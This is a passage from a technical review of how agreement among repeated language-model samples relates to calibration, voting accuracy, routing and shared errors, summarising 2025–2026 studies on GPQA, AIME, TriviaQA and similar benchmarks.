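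Most of the contradiction disappears once we look at what each study measured. Lyu and colleagues used the Brier score as their main measure, because the ECE is sensitive to the choice of bins. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It depends on accuracy and ranking as well as calibration. Suppose that a model answers directly with an agreement rate of 0.5 on every question and is right half the time. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.25. With a chain of thought, its agreement rate rises to 0.75 and it is right 95% of the time. Now its calibration error is 0.20, but its Brier score has improved to

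0.95 × (0.75 − 1)² + 0.05 × (0.75 − 0)² = 0.0875

Nakkiran and colleagues found this pattern in base models on GSM8K, where chains of thought made answers accurate but underconfident. The Brier score can therefore improve even as calibration in the strict sense gets worse.

The sampling temperature of 0.4 in the comparison by Lyu and colleagues also favours explanations over direct answers. At this temperature, a base model's direct answers vary less than they did in training. If two one-token answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1, the first rises to 0.73 at temperature 0.4, so a calibrated model becomes overconfident. Chains of thought start out underconfident, so the lower temperature probably brings them closer to calibration.

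The two studies largely agree about post-trained models. In the Qwen3 results above, a chain of thought reduced calibration error in the post-trained models but raised it in the base models. The studies could still disagree about base models, but this is hard to tell because GSM8K is the only dataset they share, and they used different sampling temperatures on it. Settling the question would require testing the same base models at temperature 1 and reporting calibration separately from accuracy.

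The Brier score for the agreement rate improved from 0.232 for LLaMA 7B to 0.154 for LLaMA 70B, but this may partly be because larger models tend to be more accurate. Instruction tuning worsened the score from 0.183 to 0.216 for Mistral 7B and from 0.202 to 0.239 for OLMo 7B, and further preference training worsened OLMo's score to 0.268. These declines are consistent with the other evidence on post-training, but they may also partly reflect changes in accuracy.

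In the study, agreement was a better confidence score than the alternatives tested. For GPT-4, the Brier score was 0.119 with the agreement rate and 0.154 with the better of two ways of asking the model to state its confidence. For LLaMA 70B, it was 0.154 with the agreement rate and 0.252 with the probability of the generated text. In an analysis with GPT-3.5 Turbo, three to five samples gave much of the benefit, and the improvement usually levelled off after 15 to 20.

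Lyu and colleagues also tried subtracting the second most common answer's share of the samples from the most common answer's share. With an agreement rate of 50%, the score is 0.01 if the second answer has 49%, but close to 0.5 if the remaining samples are split among many answers. This helped slightly with GPT-4, lowering the Brier score from 0.119 to 0.114, but the plain agreement rate was better for Codex and most open models.

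### Rewarding agreement only when the answer is right

If post-training can damage calibration, a different reward might improve it. The usual reward for correctness gives every wrong answer zero points, whether the model repeats one wrong answer or gives many different ones. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) adds a second reward that depends on how much the model's answers agree. The model answers each training question eight times. The second reward for a right answer is the fraction of the other seven answers that agree with it, and for a wrong answer it is the fraction that disagree. This is meant to train the model to answer consistently when it is right and to vary its answers when it is wrong, which is the pattern majority voting assumes.

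Suppose five of the eight samples are Canberra and three are Sydney. Each Canberra answer agrees with four of the other seven and earns 4/7, or 0.57. Each Sydney answer disagrees with five of the other seven and earns 5/7, or 0.71. The wrong answers earn more, so the second reward is safe only when combined with the reward for correctness. When Yu and colleagues used it alone on Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, fell from 19% to about 3% within 2,000 training examples. A model that is usually wrong can earn this reward by giving a different wrong answer each time.

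In the main experiment, they trained three instruction-tuned models on 10,000 HotpotQA questions with both rewards, then tested them on HotpotQA and three other sets of short questions. Confidence was e^(−H), where H is the semantic entropy of 16 samples. Confidence equals 1 when all the samples agree and falls as they disagree more. The table gives averages over the four question sets.

| Model | ECE before | ECE, correctness reward only | ECE, both rewards | AUROC before | AUROC, correctness reward only | AUROC, both rewards |
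|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.108 | 0.747 | 0.767 | 0.834 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.111 | 0.788 | 0.782 | 0.868 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.130 | 0.743 | 0.748 | 0.805 |

In these short runs, the correctness reward alone had little effect on average calibration and did not cause the large damage seen in some fully post-trained models. Adding the second reward improved both measures for every model, including on the three sets not used in training, but led to slightly lower accuracy than the correctness reward alone. On HotpotQA, Llama's accuracy rose from 19% to 31% with the correctness reward alone and to 27% with both. Averaged over the four sets, the difference in accuracy was within two points.

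The improvement in ranking is the more valuable result, because relabelling the confidence scores can correct calibration without retraining. Yu and colleagues also tried a confidence score from a classifier fitted to each model's samples. With this score, the original Llama model had an ECE of 0.029, slightly better than the retrained model's 0.031, but its AUROC was lower, at 0.750 compared with 0.792. Retraining had made the samples more informative about which answers were right.

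The reward does not, however, aim at calibration in the strict sense. Suppose that a model's best answer to a kind of question is right with probability c. The model gives that answer with probability p and otherwise gives one of very many different wrong answers. If the two rewards have equal weight, the expected total per sample is

1 + (2c − 1) × p²

The expected reward is highest at p = 1 if c is above one half, and at p = 0 if c is below it. A model that maximised this reward would give the same answer every time on questions where its best answer is right 60% of the time. Its agreement would separate likely answers from unlikely ones but would not equal the probability of being right. If a question has only two possible answers, all wrong samples give the same answer, and the expected reward is highest when the model always gives the more likely answer.

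The trained models were far from this extreme, and their calibration improved because they had started out overconfident. Longer training might not improve it further. The experiments covered only short factual answers, and the main ones used models with seven or eight billion parameters. Long answers and code would need a reliable way to decide when two outputs agree. Even for short answers, most of the judging consists of these comparisons, with 120 for every 16 samples. The method also needs training questions with known answers to determine which agreement to reward.

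## How well agreement predicts correctness in benchmark audits

Theories of training suggest which models will be well calibrated, but users of a particular model need to know how often its repeated answers are right. Two audits from the summer of 2026 measured this on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level, four-option questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The tested models missed many of the questions, so there are plenty of errors to study.

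### Fifty samples per question

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples that 53 students generated for an assignment in a graduate computer science course. The students used the nano, mini and full versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in 2025. Some compared nano with mini, some compared mini with and without a chain of thought, and the rest compared mini with the full model. Each student ran both conditions on the same questions, with 50 samples per question at temperature 1. The questions came from GPQA and AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

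Ding calculated the rank correlation between the agreement rate and whether the majority vote was right. The correlation is positive if majority votes with higher agreement tend to be right more often, and zero if there is no such tendency.

| Model | Mean agreement, GPQA | Vote accuracy, GPQA | Correlation, GPQA | Correlation, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
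| GPT-4.1 mini (three groups of students) | 0.80–0.83 | 51–52% | 0.26–0.35 | 0.52–0.59 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, chain of thought | 0.79 | 58% | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 0.20 | 0.31 |

All twelve correlations are positive, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59, but most are weak. They are higher on AIME, probably because wrong answers there can be spread across a thousand numbers. Each GPQA question has only three wrong options, and even random guessing produces an agreement rate of at least 25%.

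The full GPT-4.1 had the highest agreement on GPQA and the weakest correlation, and it was no more accurate than mini. An entry is one student's 50 samples on one question. The full model's agreement rate was at least 80% on 77% of its GPQA entries, and the vote was wrong on 48% of those. These figures imply that the vote was wrong on about 65% of the remaining entries. The vote was therefore right more often when agreement was high, but still only about half the time.

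Random variation in sampling does not explain most of these errors. On 28% of the GPQA questions, every student who tested GPT-4.1 got at least 80% agreement, but at most 30% of the samples were correct.

### Why agreement near its ceiling correlates weakly

The correlation between agreement and correctness depends on how much agreement varies across questions, as well as on how often high-agreement answers are right. Suppose that high-agreement answers are right 70% of the time and low-agreement answers 30% of the time. If half of the questions fall in each group, the correlation is 0.40. If 90% of the questions have high agreement, it drops to 0.25, even though high-agreement answers are still right 70% of the time.

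The difference in how often the two models reach 80% agreement seems to explain only a small part of GPT-4.1's low correlation. Among the students who compared the two models, mini's votes were wrong on 36% of entries with at least 80% agreement and on about 68% of the others, a gap of 32 points. For GPT-4.1 the gap was 17 points. If we split the entries only by whether agreement reached 80%, the correlation is 0.31 for mini and 0.15 for GPT-4.1. If mini had reached 80% agreement as often as GPT-4.1 did but kept its 32-point gap, its correlation would have been 0.27. Most of the drop therefore comes from GPT-4.1's repeated answers being less reliable.

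The students who collected the samples wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, so the 53 sets of runs are not fully independent. Nobody logged the exact model versions or when the runs took place, so an unnoticed model update could have affected the results. The repeated runs show that errors recur across students and prompts, but not that they persist over time. Ding also chose the main comparisons after seeing earlier analyses. Some of GPQA's official answers may be wrong too, in which case a few "confident errors" are correct answers.

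To address the missing logs, Ding repeated the comparison on 48 GPQA questions with fixed model versions and 20 samples each. GPT-4.1 again had higher agreement than mini, 0.89 compared with 0.82, and both were right 48% of the time. The correlation between agreement and correctness was lower for GPT-4.1, 0.35 compared with 0.41, but with so few questions a difference of that size could easily be chance.

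A small check on Anthropic's Claude models gave similar results, with ten samples on each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7, the largest of the three tested, averaged 0.94 agreement, and its votes were right 58% of the time. The mid-sized Sonnet 4.6 was right 63% of the time, a difference of about two questions. When at least 80% of samples agreed, the vote was wrong 20% of the time for Sonnet, 36% for Opus and 43% for the small Haiku 4.5. Ding could not control the temperature in this check. Also, 58% accuracy is low for a leading model of 2026, so the setup may not reflect how Opus performs in normal use.

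### Stated confidence, P(True) and shuffled options

Agreement predicted correctness weakly, but at least as well as two common alternatives. On 50 GPQA questions with GPT-4.1 mini, Ding compared it with the model's stated confidence, averaged over ten ratings from 0 to 100, and with P(True), the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its most common answer is correct. The correlation with whether that answer was correct was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). The uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, so the order could change with more questions. However, in earlier comparisons by Farquhar and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues, agreement also beat asking the model to judge its own answers.

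The model gave a usable rating of its stated confidence on only 39 of the 50 GPQA questions and 3 of the 50 AIME questions, and nearly all the AIME ratings were around 92. Averaging the signals' ranks into a combined score gave a correlation of 0.30, no better than agreement alone, but it lowered the calibration error from 0.30 to 0.13. That improvement may mean little, because averaged ranks tend to fall near one half, which is close to the model's accuracy on GPQA.

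On multiple-choice questions, some agreement reflects an option's position rather than its content. Ding took 48 GPQA questions, with the right answers spread evenly over the letters A to D, and drew 50 samples for the original order and each of two random reorderings. GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer in all three orders on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 did so on 56%. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, regardless of its text.

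Reordering also lowered the accuracy of mini's votes from 50% to 29%, and of GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%. A bias against D would not be enough to explain this, because the right answer was no more likely to be D after the reordering than before. With 48 questions, chance could account for part of the drop. An agreement rate measured with one fixed order can be misleadingly high. If the options were reordered for every sample, a preference for a position would show up as disagreement.

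### Voting on questions the model usually gets wrong

The other audit tested voting itself, on two older and much smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Utkarsh Bahuguna drew 64 samples from each model on each of the 198 GPQA questions, at temperature 0.7. For each question, he compared the chance that a single sample is right with the chance that a vote of 64 is. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Yet average accuracy rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

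Both results follow from how often the model's most common answer is wrong. On questions where it is wrong, a large vote removes nearly all the chance that a single sample had of being right, as the jury theorem implies. Votes over 64 samples were wrong on 63.1% of questions for Qwen and 68.7% for Llama, slightly more than the shares that voting harmed. The shares differ presumably because voting cannot hurt on a question that the model never answers correctly.

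Voting can raise average accuracy even when it lowers accuracy on most questions. Suppose a model faces ten questions. On six of them, its most common answer is wrong and 20% of its samples are right. On the other four, its most common answer is right and 55% of its samples are right. With enough samples, voting lowers accuracy from 20% to 0% on each of the six and raises it from 55% to 100% on each of the four, so average accuracy rises from 34% for a single sample to 40%.

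The 56.6% figure therefore largely restates the vote's error rate and is not by itself a reason to avoid voting. A drop from 2% to zero counts the same in it as the largest drop, which was 47 points. The largest gain was 70 points. The average change is a more useful measure for someone who cannot tell which questions voting helps and which it hurts.

The average gain from voting is not very reliable either. Bahuguna used 47 questions to form his predictions and registered them before testing the other 151. On those 151, Qwen was right 31.8% of the time with or without voting, while Llama improved from 25.2% to 30.5% with voting. Llama's single answers were barely better than guessing, so Qwen is the more informative case.

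### Looking for a sign of when to vote

If a signal that takes little compute could identify the questions on which voting lowers accuracy, a system could return a single sample for those questions and vote on the rest. Bahuguna tried three such signals, and none worked.

One rule drew eight samples and returned their most common answer if at least six agreed. Otherwise it took a vote of 64 samples. It was right 36.8% of the time with Qwen and 31.2% with Llama, almost exactly the same as always taking the vote of 64, and none of the 22 settings tested did meaningfully better. This kind of rule could hardly have raised accuracy much, because when six of eight samples agree, a vote of 64 will usually return the same answer. The rule mainly reduces the number of samples, to an average of 40 per question with Qwen and 46 with Llama instead of 64.

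Agreement was also a poor guide to whether the vote was right. Qwen's votes were right on 52.5% of questions where the agreement rate was at least 0.75, 27.7% where it was between 0.5 and 0.75, and 33.9% where it was lower. For Llama, the corresponding figures were 28.6%, 33.3% and 30.4%. Only 35 of Llama's questions were in the top group, so these differences could be due to chance, and agreement seems not to have helped predict whether its answers were right. Bahuguna leaves the reason open.

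Another rule used the entropy of the model's token probabilities, averaged over the whole chain of thought. It barely changed accuracy because the average mostly reflected how predictable the prose was. Qwen's chains averaged 602 tokens, only one of which was the answer.

Bahuguna then measured Qwen's confidence when it wrote its answer, as the gap in log-probability between the letter it chose and the next most likely letter. On a set of 69 fresh questions, even samples that disagreed with the most common answer had a median gap of at least 20.4, which corresponds to odds of more than 700 million to one in favour of the chosen letter. This is probably because the reasoning has already settled the answer by the time the model writes the letter.

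Across the benchmark, 82% of correct samples and 76% of incorrect ones had a gap above 10, so the gap helps slightly to predict which questions the model gets right. Among samples of the *same* question, the gap did not detectably differ between correct and incorrect ones. It therefore does not appear to help in choosing between conflicting answers, although no full voting rule was built on it, and a more complicated rule might do better.

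Later versions of the paper withdraw or narrow several claims. In the first version, Bahuguna attributed the failure of both agreement and entropy to confidence not tracking correctness. He dropped that explanation because averaged entropy turned out not to measure confidence in the answer. He also withdrew a description of GPQA as uniformly hard, since some of its questions were easy for the models. The second version reported three results for a method of estimating the best number of votes from a few samples, but the original run left no results file. He repeated the run 20 times, having decided beforehand that a result had to recur at least 16 times to count. The three results recurred 8, 14 and 14 times, so he marked all three as unsupported. The shares of questions that voting harmed did not change.

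### Picking an answer

The audits support choosing an answer by vote when there is enough compute for extra samples, though the average improvement is modest. Weighting the votes by confidence adds little. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices (2026)* tested seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations beat a plain vote by a statistically reliable margin. The weights seldom changed the answer, and when they did, the new answer was right 56.3% of the time.

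Voting has fewer errors to correct on easier questions. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) drew five answers from each of eight models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. For the six strongest models, all from 2025, the five answers matched on 89% to 95% of the questions, and voting added less than two points. Ku concludes that the remaining errors repeat in every sample and resist voting, but GPT-5's results suggest otherwise. Voting raised its accuracy from 97.3% to 99.0%, correcting 18 of 28 errors and introducing none. However, GPT-5's single answers were right 98.8% of the time in a separate run, so the first answers in this comparison may have been unusually poor.

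### Accepting answers automatically

A system that accepts answers without human review needs a level of agreement above which answers are right often enough. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) measured how often high-agreement answers were right for two stronger models, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on finance exam questions and calculations over financial tables. They asked each question in its original form and in three altered versions, such as a paraphrase, a translation or a reordering of the options. They used the entropy of the answers to score agreement from 0 to 1, and set a threshold of 0.8. The table compares their results with those of the two GPQA audits. Some of the figures are derived from the published ones.

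| Model and questions | Threshold | Answers above it | Wrong above it | Wrong below it | Share of all errors above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, GPQA | 75% | 18% | 71% | 68% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 75% | 30% | 47% | 70% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1, GPQA | 80% | 77% | 48% | 65% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with chain of thought, GPQA | 80% | 59% | 28% | 62% | 39% |
| GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, finance | 0.8 | 90% | 6% | 34% | 60% |

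The same threshold can leave an error rate of 6% or 48%, depending on the model and the questions. The finance filter reaches the 80% accuracy required by the earlier +1 and −4 scoring, but none of the GPQA filters do.

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that 60% of the errors lie above the threshold, partly because 90% of the answers do. Accepting only these answers lowers the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. They also report that stricter thresholds hardly help, but their scoring guarantees this for multiple-choice questions. With four answers per question, the score is 1 if all match and 0.59 if one differs, so every threshold between those values accepts the same unanimous answers. A finer distinction would require more answers per question.

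Average accuracy above a threshold can also hide the errors that matter most. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, tested 34 open models on 200 radiology questions. A radiologist had marked which wrong options could lead to serious harm. When the models answered without reference material, a confidence score based on repeated sampling averaged 94.9% on right answers and 87.8% on these high-risk errors. Such errors made up 12.0% of the answers, and two-thirds of them had a confidence of at least 80%. Voting changed the results by at most one point in the models they tried it on.

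Anyone who wants to accept answers automatically should therefore check the error rate on a labelled sample of their own questions, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. With 200 labelled answers above the threshold, an error rate near 6% has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. They should repeat the check when the model changes. The newest models in these audits are GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and no published audit appears to cover the frontier models released since.

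### Deciding where to spend more computation

Agreement is a more dependable guide to when to stop sampling, because it only has to predict which answer a larger vote would return, whether or not that answer is right. In a simulation on the students' data, Ding stopped sampling as soon as a consensus formed, which took an average of 19.8 samples instead of 50 and gave the same error rate. GPT-4.1 mini with a chain of thought needed 82% fewer samples. Loo reports that an earlier method of this kind, Adaptive-Consistency, used up to 7.9 times fewer samples and lost less than 0.1% in accuracy.

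Sending low-agreement questions to a larger model is harder to get right, because the larger model has to do better on those questions. In Ding's simulation on GPQA, sending them to GPT-4.1 gave at most 36% accuracy, compared with 34% when the questions sent were chosen at random. Using GPT-4.1 mini for every question did better, at 40%, because the full model was no better than mini.

In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) found a case where routing did raise accuracy. They drew ten answers from Gemma 3 1B to each of 250 GSM8K problems and sent the problems whose answers had the highest semantic entropy to the 12B version. Entropy identified the small model's errors well (AUROC 0.871). It was worse at identifying the problems that the small model got wrong and the large one got right (AUROC 0.734), because the small model's uncertainty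 is a poor guide to what the large model can do.

Sending 56% of the problems to the large model gave an accuracy of 52.8%, compared with 48.4% for the large model alone and 43.5% when the same number of problems were sent at random. Routing beat the large model because it kept some of the smaller model's correct answers to problems the large model would have got wrong. Both models could write at most 256 tokens per answer, which may have lowered their scores.

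The higher accuracy came at a higher price. Let one answer from the small model cost 1 unit and one from the large model γ units. If the system draws k small-model answers to every question and passes on a share r, the average cost per question is

k + rγ

The large model has about 12 times as many parameters, so Pishehvar and colleagues set γ at 12. With ten samples and 56% of queries sent to the large model (r = 0.56), routing uses 16.7 units of compute, compared with 12 for always calling the large model. With five samples, the AUROC was about the same, and several settings matched or beat the large model's accuracy using 9.8 to 11.6 units.

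They also recommend comparing agreement with a simple measure of how hard a question looks. On artificial arithmetic problems, semantic entropy detected errors with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.87 in two runs, but a rule that only counted digits and operations, without running any model, did about as well, with 0.84 and 0.83. On GSM8K, by contrast, semantic entropy clearly beat a difficulty measure based on the number of steps in the official solution.

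Agreement between different models can also be used to decide when to query more models. *LLMs as a Jury (2026)* accepts an answer if two models agree and otherwise queries a panel of four. On GPQA this scored 36.9%, compared with 28.8% for a vote among one model's samples at the same average cost. Some of the gain may come from adding better models to the panel.

All these results come from benchmarks. There seem to be no published error rates from deployed systems that accept or route answers by agreement, and the nearest examples do not show how often such systems are wrong. *Self-Evolving LLMs via Continual Instruction Tuning (2025)* reports that at Tencent, content that a model classifies with high enough confidence skips human review. The paper judges the system by the share of content that skips review, not by how many of the automatic decisions are wrong. *The Judge Knows When It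 Knows (2026)* describes a tool that predicts which of two web page designs will do better with customers and declines to answer when its confidence is low. The tool's developers leave that feature off by default until a larger test on their partners' data confirms that it works.

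## Errors shared across samples and across models

Many wrong answers in the benchmark audits had high agreement, so more samples would mostly have repeated them. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, study the extreme case, in which a model gives the same wrong answer every time. They compare the model's greedy answer with 15 samples at temperature 0.5. They call a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples match its meaning, and an inconsistent error otherwise.

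The definition is less strict than it sounds, because a model that gives a wrong answer with probability 0.95 will give it 15 times in a row 46% of the time. The low temperature also hides some variation.

### How repeated errors change with model size

Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error for nine instruction-tuned models on TriviaQA.

| Model | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent share |
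|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,124 | 23,560 | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,884 | 23,838 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3,819 | 8,165 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,303 | 31,076 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6,531 | 27,987 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4,837 | 18,475 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5,100 | 17,963 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29% |

Inconsistent errors fell by more than 60% from the smallest model to the largest in both families, while self-consistent errors more than tripled for Llama and doubled for Qwen. Tan and colleagues conclude that self-consistent errors persist as models grow. However, all of the increase occurred among the small models. Llama's self-consistent errors fell by 21% from 8 to 70 billion parameters, and Qwen's fell by 26% from 7 to 72 billion.

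The counts also don't show that unanimous answers become less reliable as models grow. Larger models answer more questions correctly, and probably give more unanimous correct answers, so the share of unanimous answers that are wrong may well have fallen. Users would need to know that share, but the paper does not report it.

### Detecting repeated errors

Tan and colleagues built pairs of test sets to compare ways of detecting the two kinds of error. The sets in each pair had the same number of right and wrong answers, but one contained only self-consistent errors and the other only inconsistent errors. The table shows AUROCs averaged over four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets, TriviaQA and the science question set SciQ.

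| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Classifier on the model's hidden states | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| The same, trained on the other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Classifier with a second model added | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| The same, trained on the other question set | 0.92 | 0.83 |

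The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition. Self-consistent errors have an entropy of about zero, so a right answer can at best tie with them. If 92% of the right answers are also unanimous and the rest vary, the AUROC is half of 0.92, or 0.46. The results for the other detectors are more informative because those detectors get worse too, even though they do not count samples. A model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes, still contain some evidence of repeated errors, but a classifier needs labelled answers to learn to use that evidence.

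The methods in the last two rows add evidence from a second model, usually Qwen2.5 14B. This model reads the first model's answer without writing one of its own, and a classifier trained on its hidden states produces another error score. The final score is a weighted average of the two. On self-consistent TriviaQA errors from Qwen2.5 7B, a 3-billion-parameter Llama raised the AUROC from 0.866 to 0.883, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama raised it to 0.951. Qwen models of similar sizes raised it slightly less, to 0.871 and 0.938. Using a second model from a different family therefore seems to help a little, but size matters more, probably because a larger model has learned more of the answers.

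### How much a stable preference explains

Wrong samples might agree so strongly simply because a model has one most likely wrong answer to each question, which independent draws then repeat. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the agreement this explains in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, using the GPT-4.1 samples that students had collected for Ding's audit. Most questions had several runs of 50 samples, usually from different students. The method has four steps.

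1. Set aside one run in which the majority vote was wrong.
2. From the other runs on that question, estimate how often the model is right and how its wrong answers are divided.
3. Simulate many runs of independent samples with these probabilities, and keep the ones in which the vote is wrong.
4. Divide the average agreement in the simulated runs by the average agreement in the real ones.

The result is called the coverage. A coverage of 1 means that a stable preference reproduces all the agreement on wrong answers. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, agreement averaged about 0.87 in the real wrong runs and 0.79 in the simulated ones, so the coverage was about 0.91 (0.79 / 0.87). When the simulation instead spread wrong samples evenly over the wrong options, agreement was only about 0.38.

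Across the three sizes of GPT-4.1, coverage was 0.81 to 0.93 on GPQA and 0.59 to 0.78 on AIME. The shortfall on AIME could arise if the most common wrong answer differed between runs. For example, if 90% of the samples are 12 in half of the runs and 90% are 15 in the other half, real agreement is 0.9 in every run. But the pooled estimate gives each answer 45%, so simulated agreement is about 0.5 and coverage is only 0.56.

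This explanation fits how the data were collected, since the students wrote their own prompts. When Zhang and colleagues let the favoured answer vary between simulated runs, the simulation produced 1.4 to 2.1 times the observed agreement on AIME. Variation between runs is therefore more than enough to explain the shortfall, though the simulation overshoots too far to measure precisely how much that variation contributes. Separate samples from one fixed model and prompt are independent by construction, so the shortfall more likely comes from differences in the prompts, settings or model versions than from dependence between samples, which the paper also mentions as a possible cause.

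Zhang and colleagues then collected new samples from five open-weight models with 9 to 122 billion parameters, two from the Gemma 4 family and three from Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8. Each model answered every question in four runs of 32 samples, all with the same prompt and temperature. Coverage was between 1.00 and 1.06 in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. It slightly exceeded 1 because the estimates came from only three other runs, which makes preferences look more concentrated than they are.

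Either the model family or the sampling procedure could explain the contrast between GPT-4.1 and the open-weight models, because all the GPT-4.1 samples came from students using their own prompts and all the open-weight samples came from one fixed procedure. Running GPT-4.1 repeatedly with one prompt would separate the two explanations. Given how sampling works, its coverage should then also be close to 1.

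### Where the preferences come from

A stable preference explains why the samples agree, but not why the model prefers a wrong answer. One possible cause is a misconception common in the training text. Tan and colleagues describe a model that always names aluminium as the lightest widely used structural metal. The right answer is magnesium, but they found blogs and informal articles that say aluminium. They present this as a case study because confirming the cause would require access to the training data.

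Controlled training experiments give some support to this account. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes models trained on text that gives contradictory answers to the same questions. When the wrong answers followed a coherent false rule, the models generally did not prefer the right ones at any size tested. They did prefer the truth to one false rule of a different kind, and the paper does not establish which properties of a rule matter. Training on text therefore does not guarantee that a model will prefer the truth to an equally common systematic falsehood.

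Still, popularity in text doesn't fully explain what models prefer. In *The One-Word Census* (2026), 105 models named one member of each of 96 categories. They converged strongly, and Sahara made up 99% of the answers in its category. But the most common answer was also the most frequent word in general text in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" appears more often in text than "carrot", yet it made up only 4 of 828 answers for vegetables. These questions have no wrong answers, and word frequency doesn't measure how often a claim appears, so the result doesn't rule out misconceptions as a cause of errors.

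Some wrong options also attract both people and models. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) compared the wrong options that Qwen models chose with those that students chose. When wrong, the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) picked the students' most common wrong option 51.6% of the time, and the largest (72 billion) picked it 59.3% of the time. Choosing at random among three wrong options would give 33%. The overlap may arise because models learn from text containing the same mistakes, or because some wrong options closely resemble the right one. In another of Tan and colleagues' examples, a model confuses a full moon with a new moon, an error that either cause could explain.

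The best evidence about what causes shared errors concerns memorised shortcuts, because researchers can change a familiar problem and see whether models still give the old answer. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven leading models on 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 altered versions of them. The models solved the originals almost perfectly, but on the altered versions they often gave memorised solutions that no longer fitted. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) used puzzles altered to be trivially easy, and even models trained to reason at length gave the original puzzle's solution about a fifth of the time.

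*ReverseMath* (2026) rewrites math problems to ask for a different quantity. One model correctly derived the new answer, −1, then argued that a number of feet can't be negative and changed its answer to 20, the answer to the original problem. This happened more often on older benchmarks, which are more likely to be in the training data. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) formally describes such shortcuts as cases where another association appears more often in the training text than the one the prompt supports.

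A familiar format can mislead a model even without a memorised answer. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine recent models on questions that look like riddles but have plain, literal answers. All except Gemini 3.1 Pro looked for a clever solution on more than a third of them. Memory still seemed to help with real riddles. Given the first 40% of each riddle, models could complete up to 43% of them almost word for word, and the models that recalled more riddles also solved more.

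However, agreement between models does not always indicate a memorised answer. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) removed clues from published puzzles so that each had several valid solutions. Pairs drawn from three models had the same favourite solution in 119 of 144 comparisons, but only 39 of these shared favourites (33%) matched the published solution, compared with the 42% expected if each model chose at random. The paper instead links the favourites to the order in which models search for solutions. These favourites were valid answers, but a shared search order could also lead different models to the same mistake.

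### Do different models make the same mistakes?

If a wrong preference is peculiar to one model, asking another should expose it. Tan and colleagues found that other models repeated only 5% to 29% of Qwen2.5 7B's self-consistent errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found less encouraging results on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong on the Helm leaderboard, which covers 71 models, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On a HuggingFace leaderboard of 349 models, where most questions have ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

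The two studies measured shared errors differently. Tan and colleagues counted an error as shared only if the second model also gave that wrong answer in every sample, and their total includes questions that the second model answered correctly. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong. Their questions were also multiple choice, so the models had fewer ways to disagree.

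Shared errors weaken the evidence from agreement. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of questions and choose the same wrong option on a third of those, so when they agree, they are right 98% of the time. Now suppose their errors overlap, so that both are wrong on 12% of questions and choose the same wrong option on 60% of those. Both are then right on 72% of questions and agree on a wrong option on 7.2%. When they agree, they are right 91% of the time, which is still better than the 80% from one model.

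Kim and colleagues found that errors overlapped more between models from the same company and, on HuggingFace, between models with the same architecture. Errors also overlapped more between more accurate models. Their regression implies that two average Helm models from different companies give the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both miss, compared with about 74% when each model is one standard deviation more accurate. Some of this increase may come from mistakes in the answer key, since two accurate models that both give the true answer would count as sharing an error. Accurate models also fail mainly on harder questions, which may contain more attractive wrong options.

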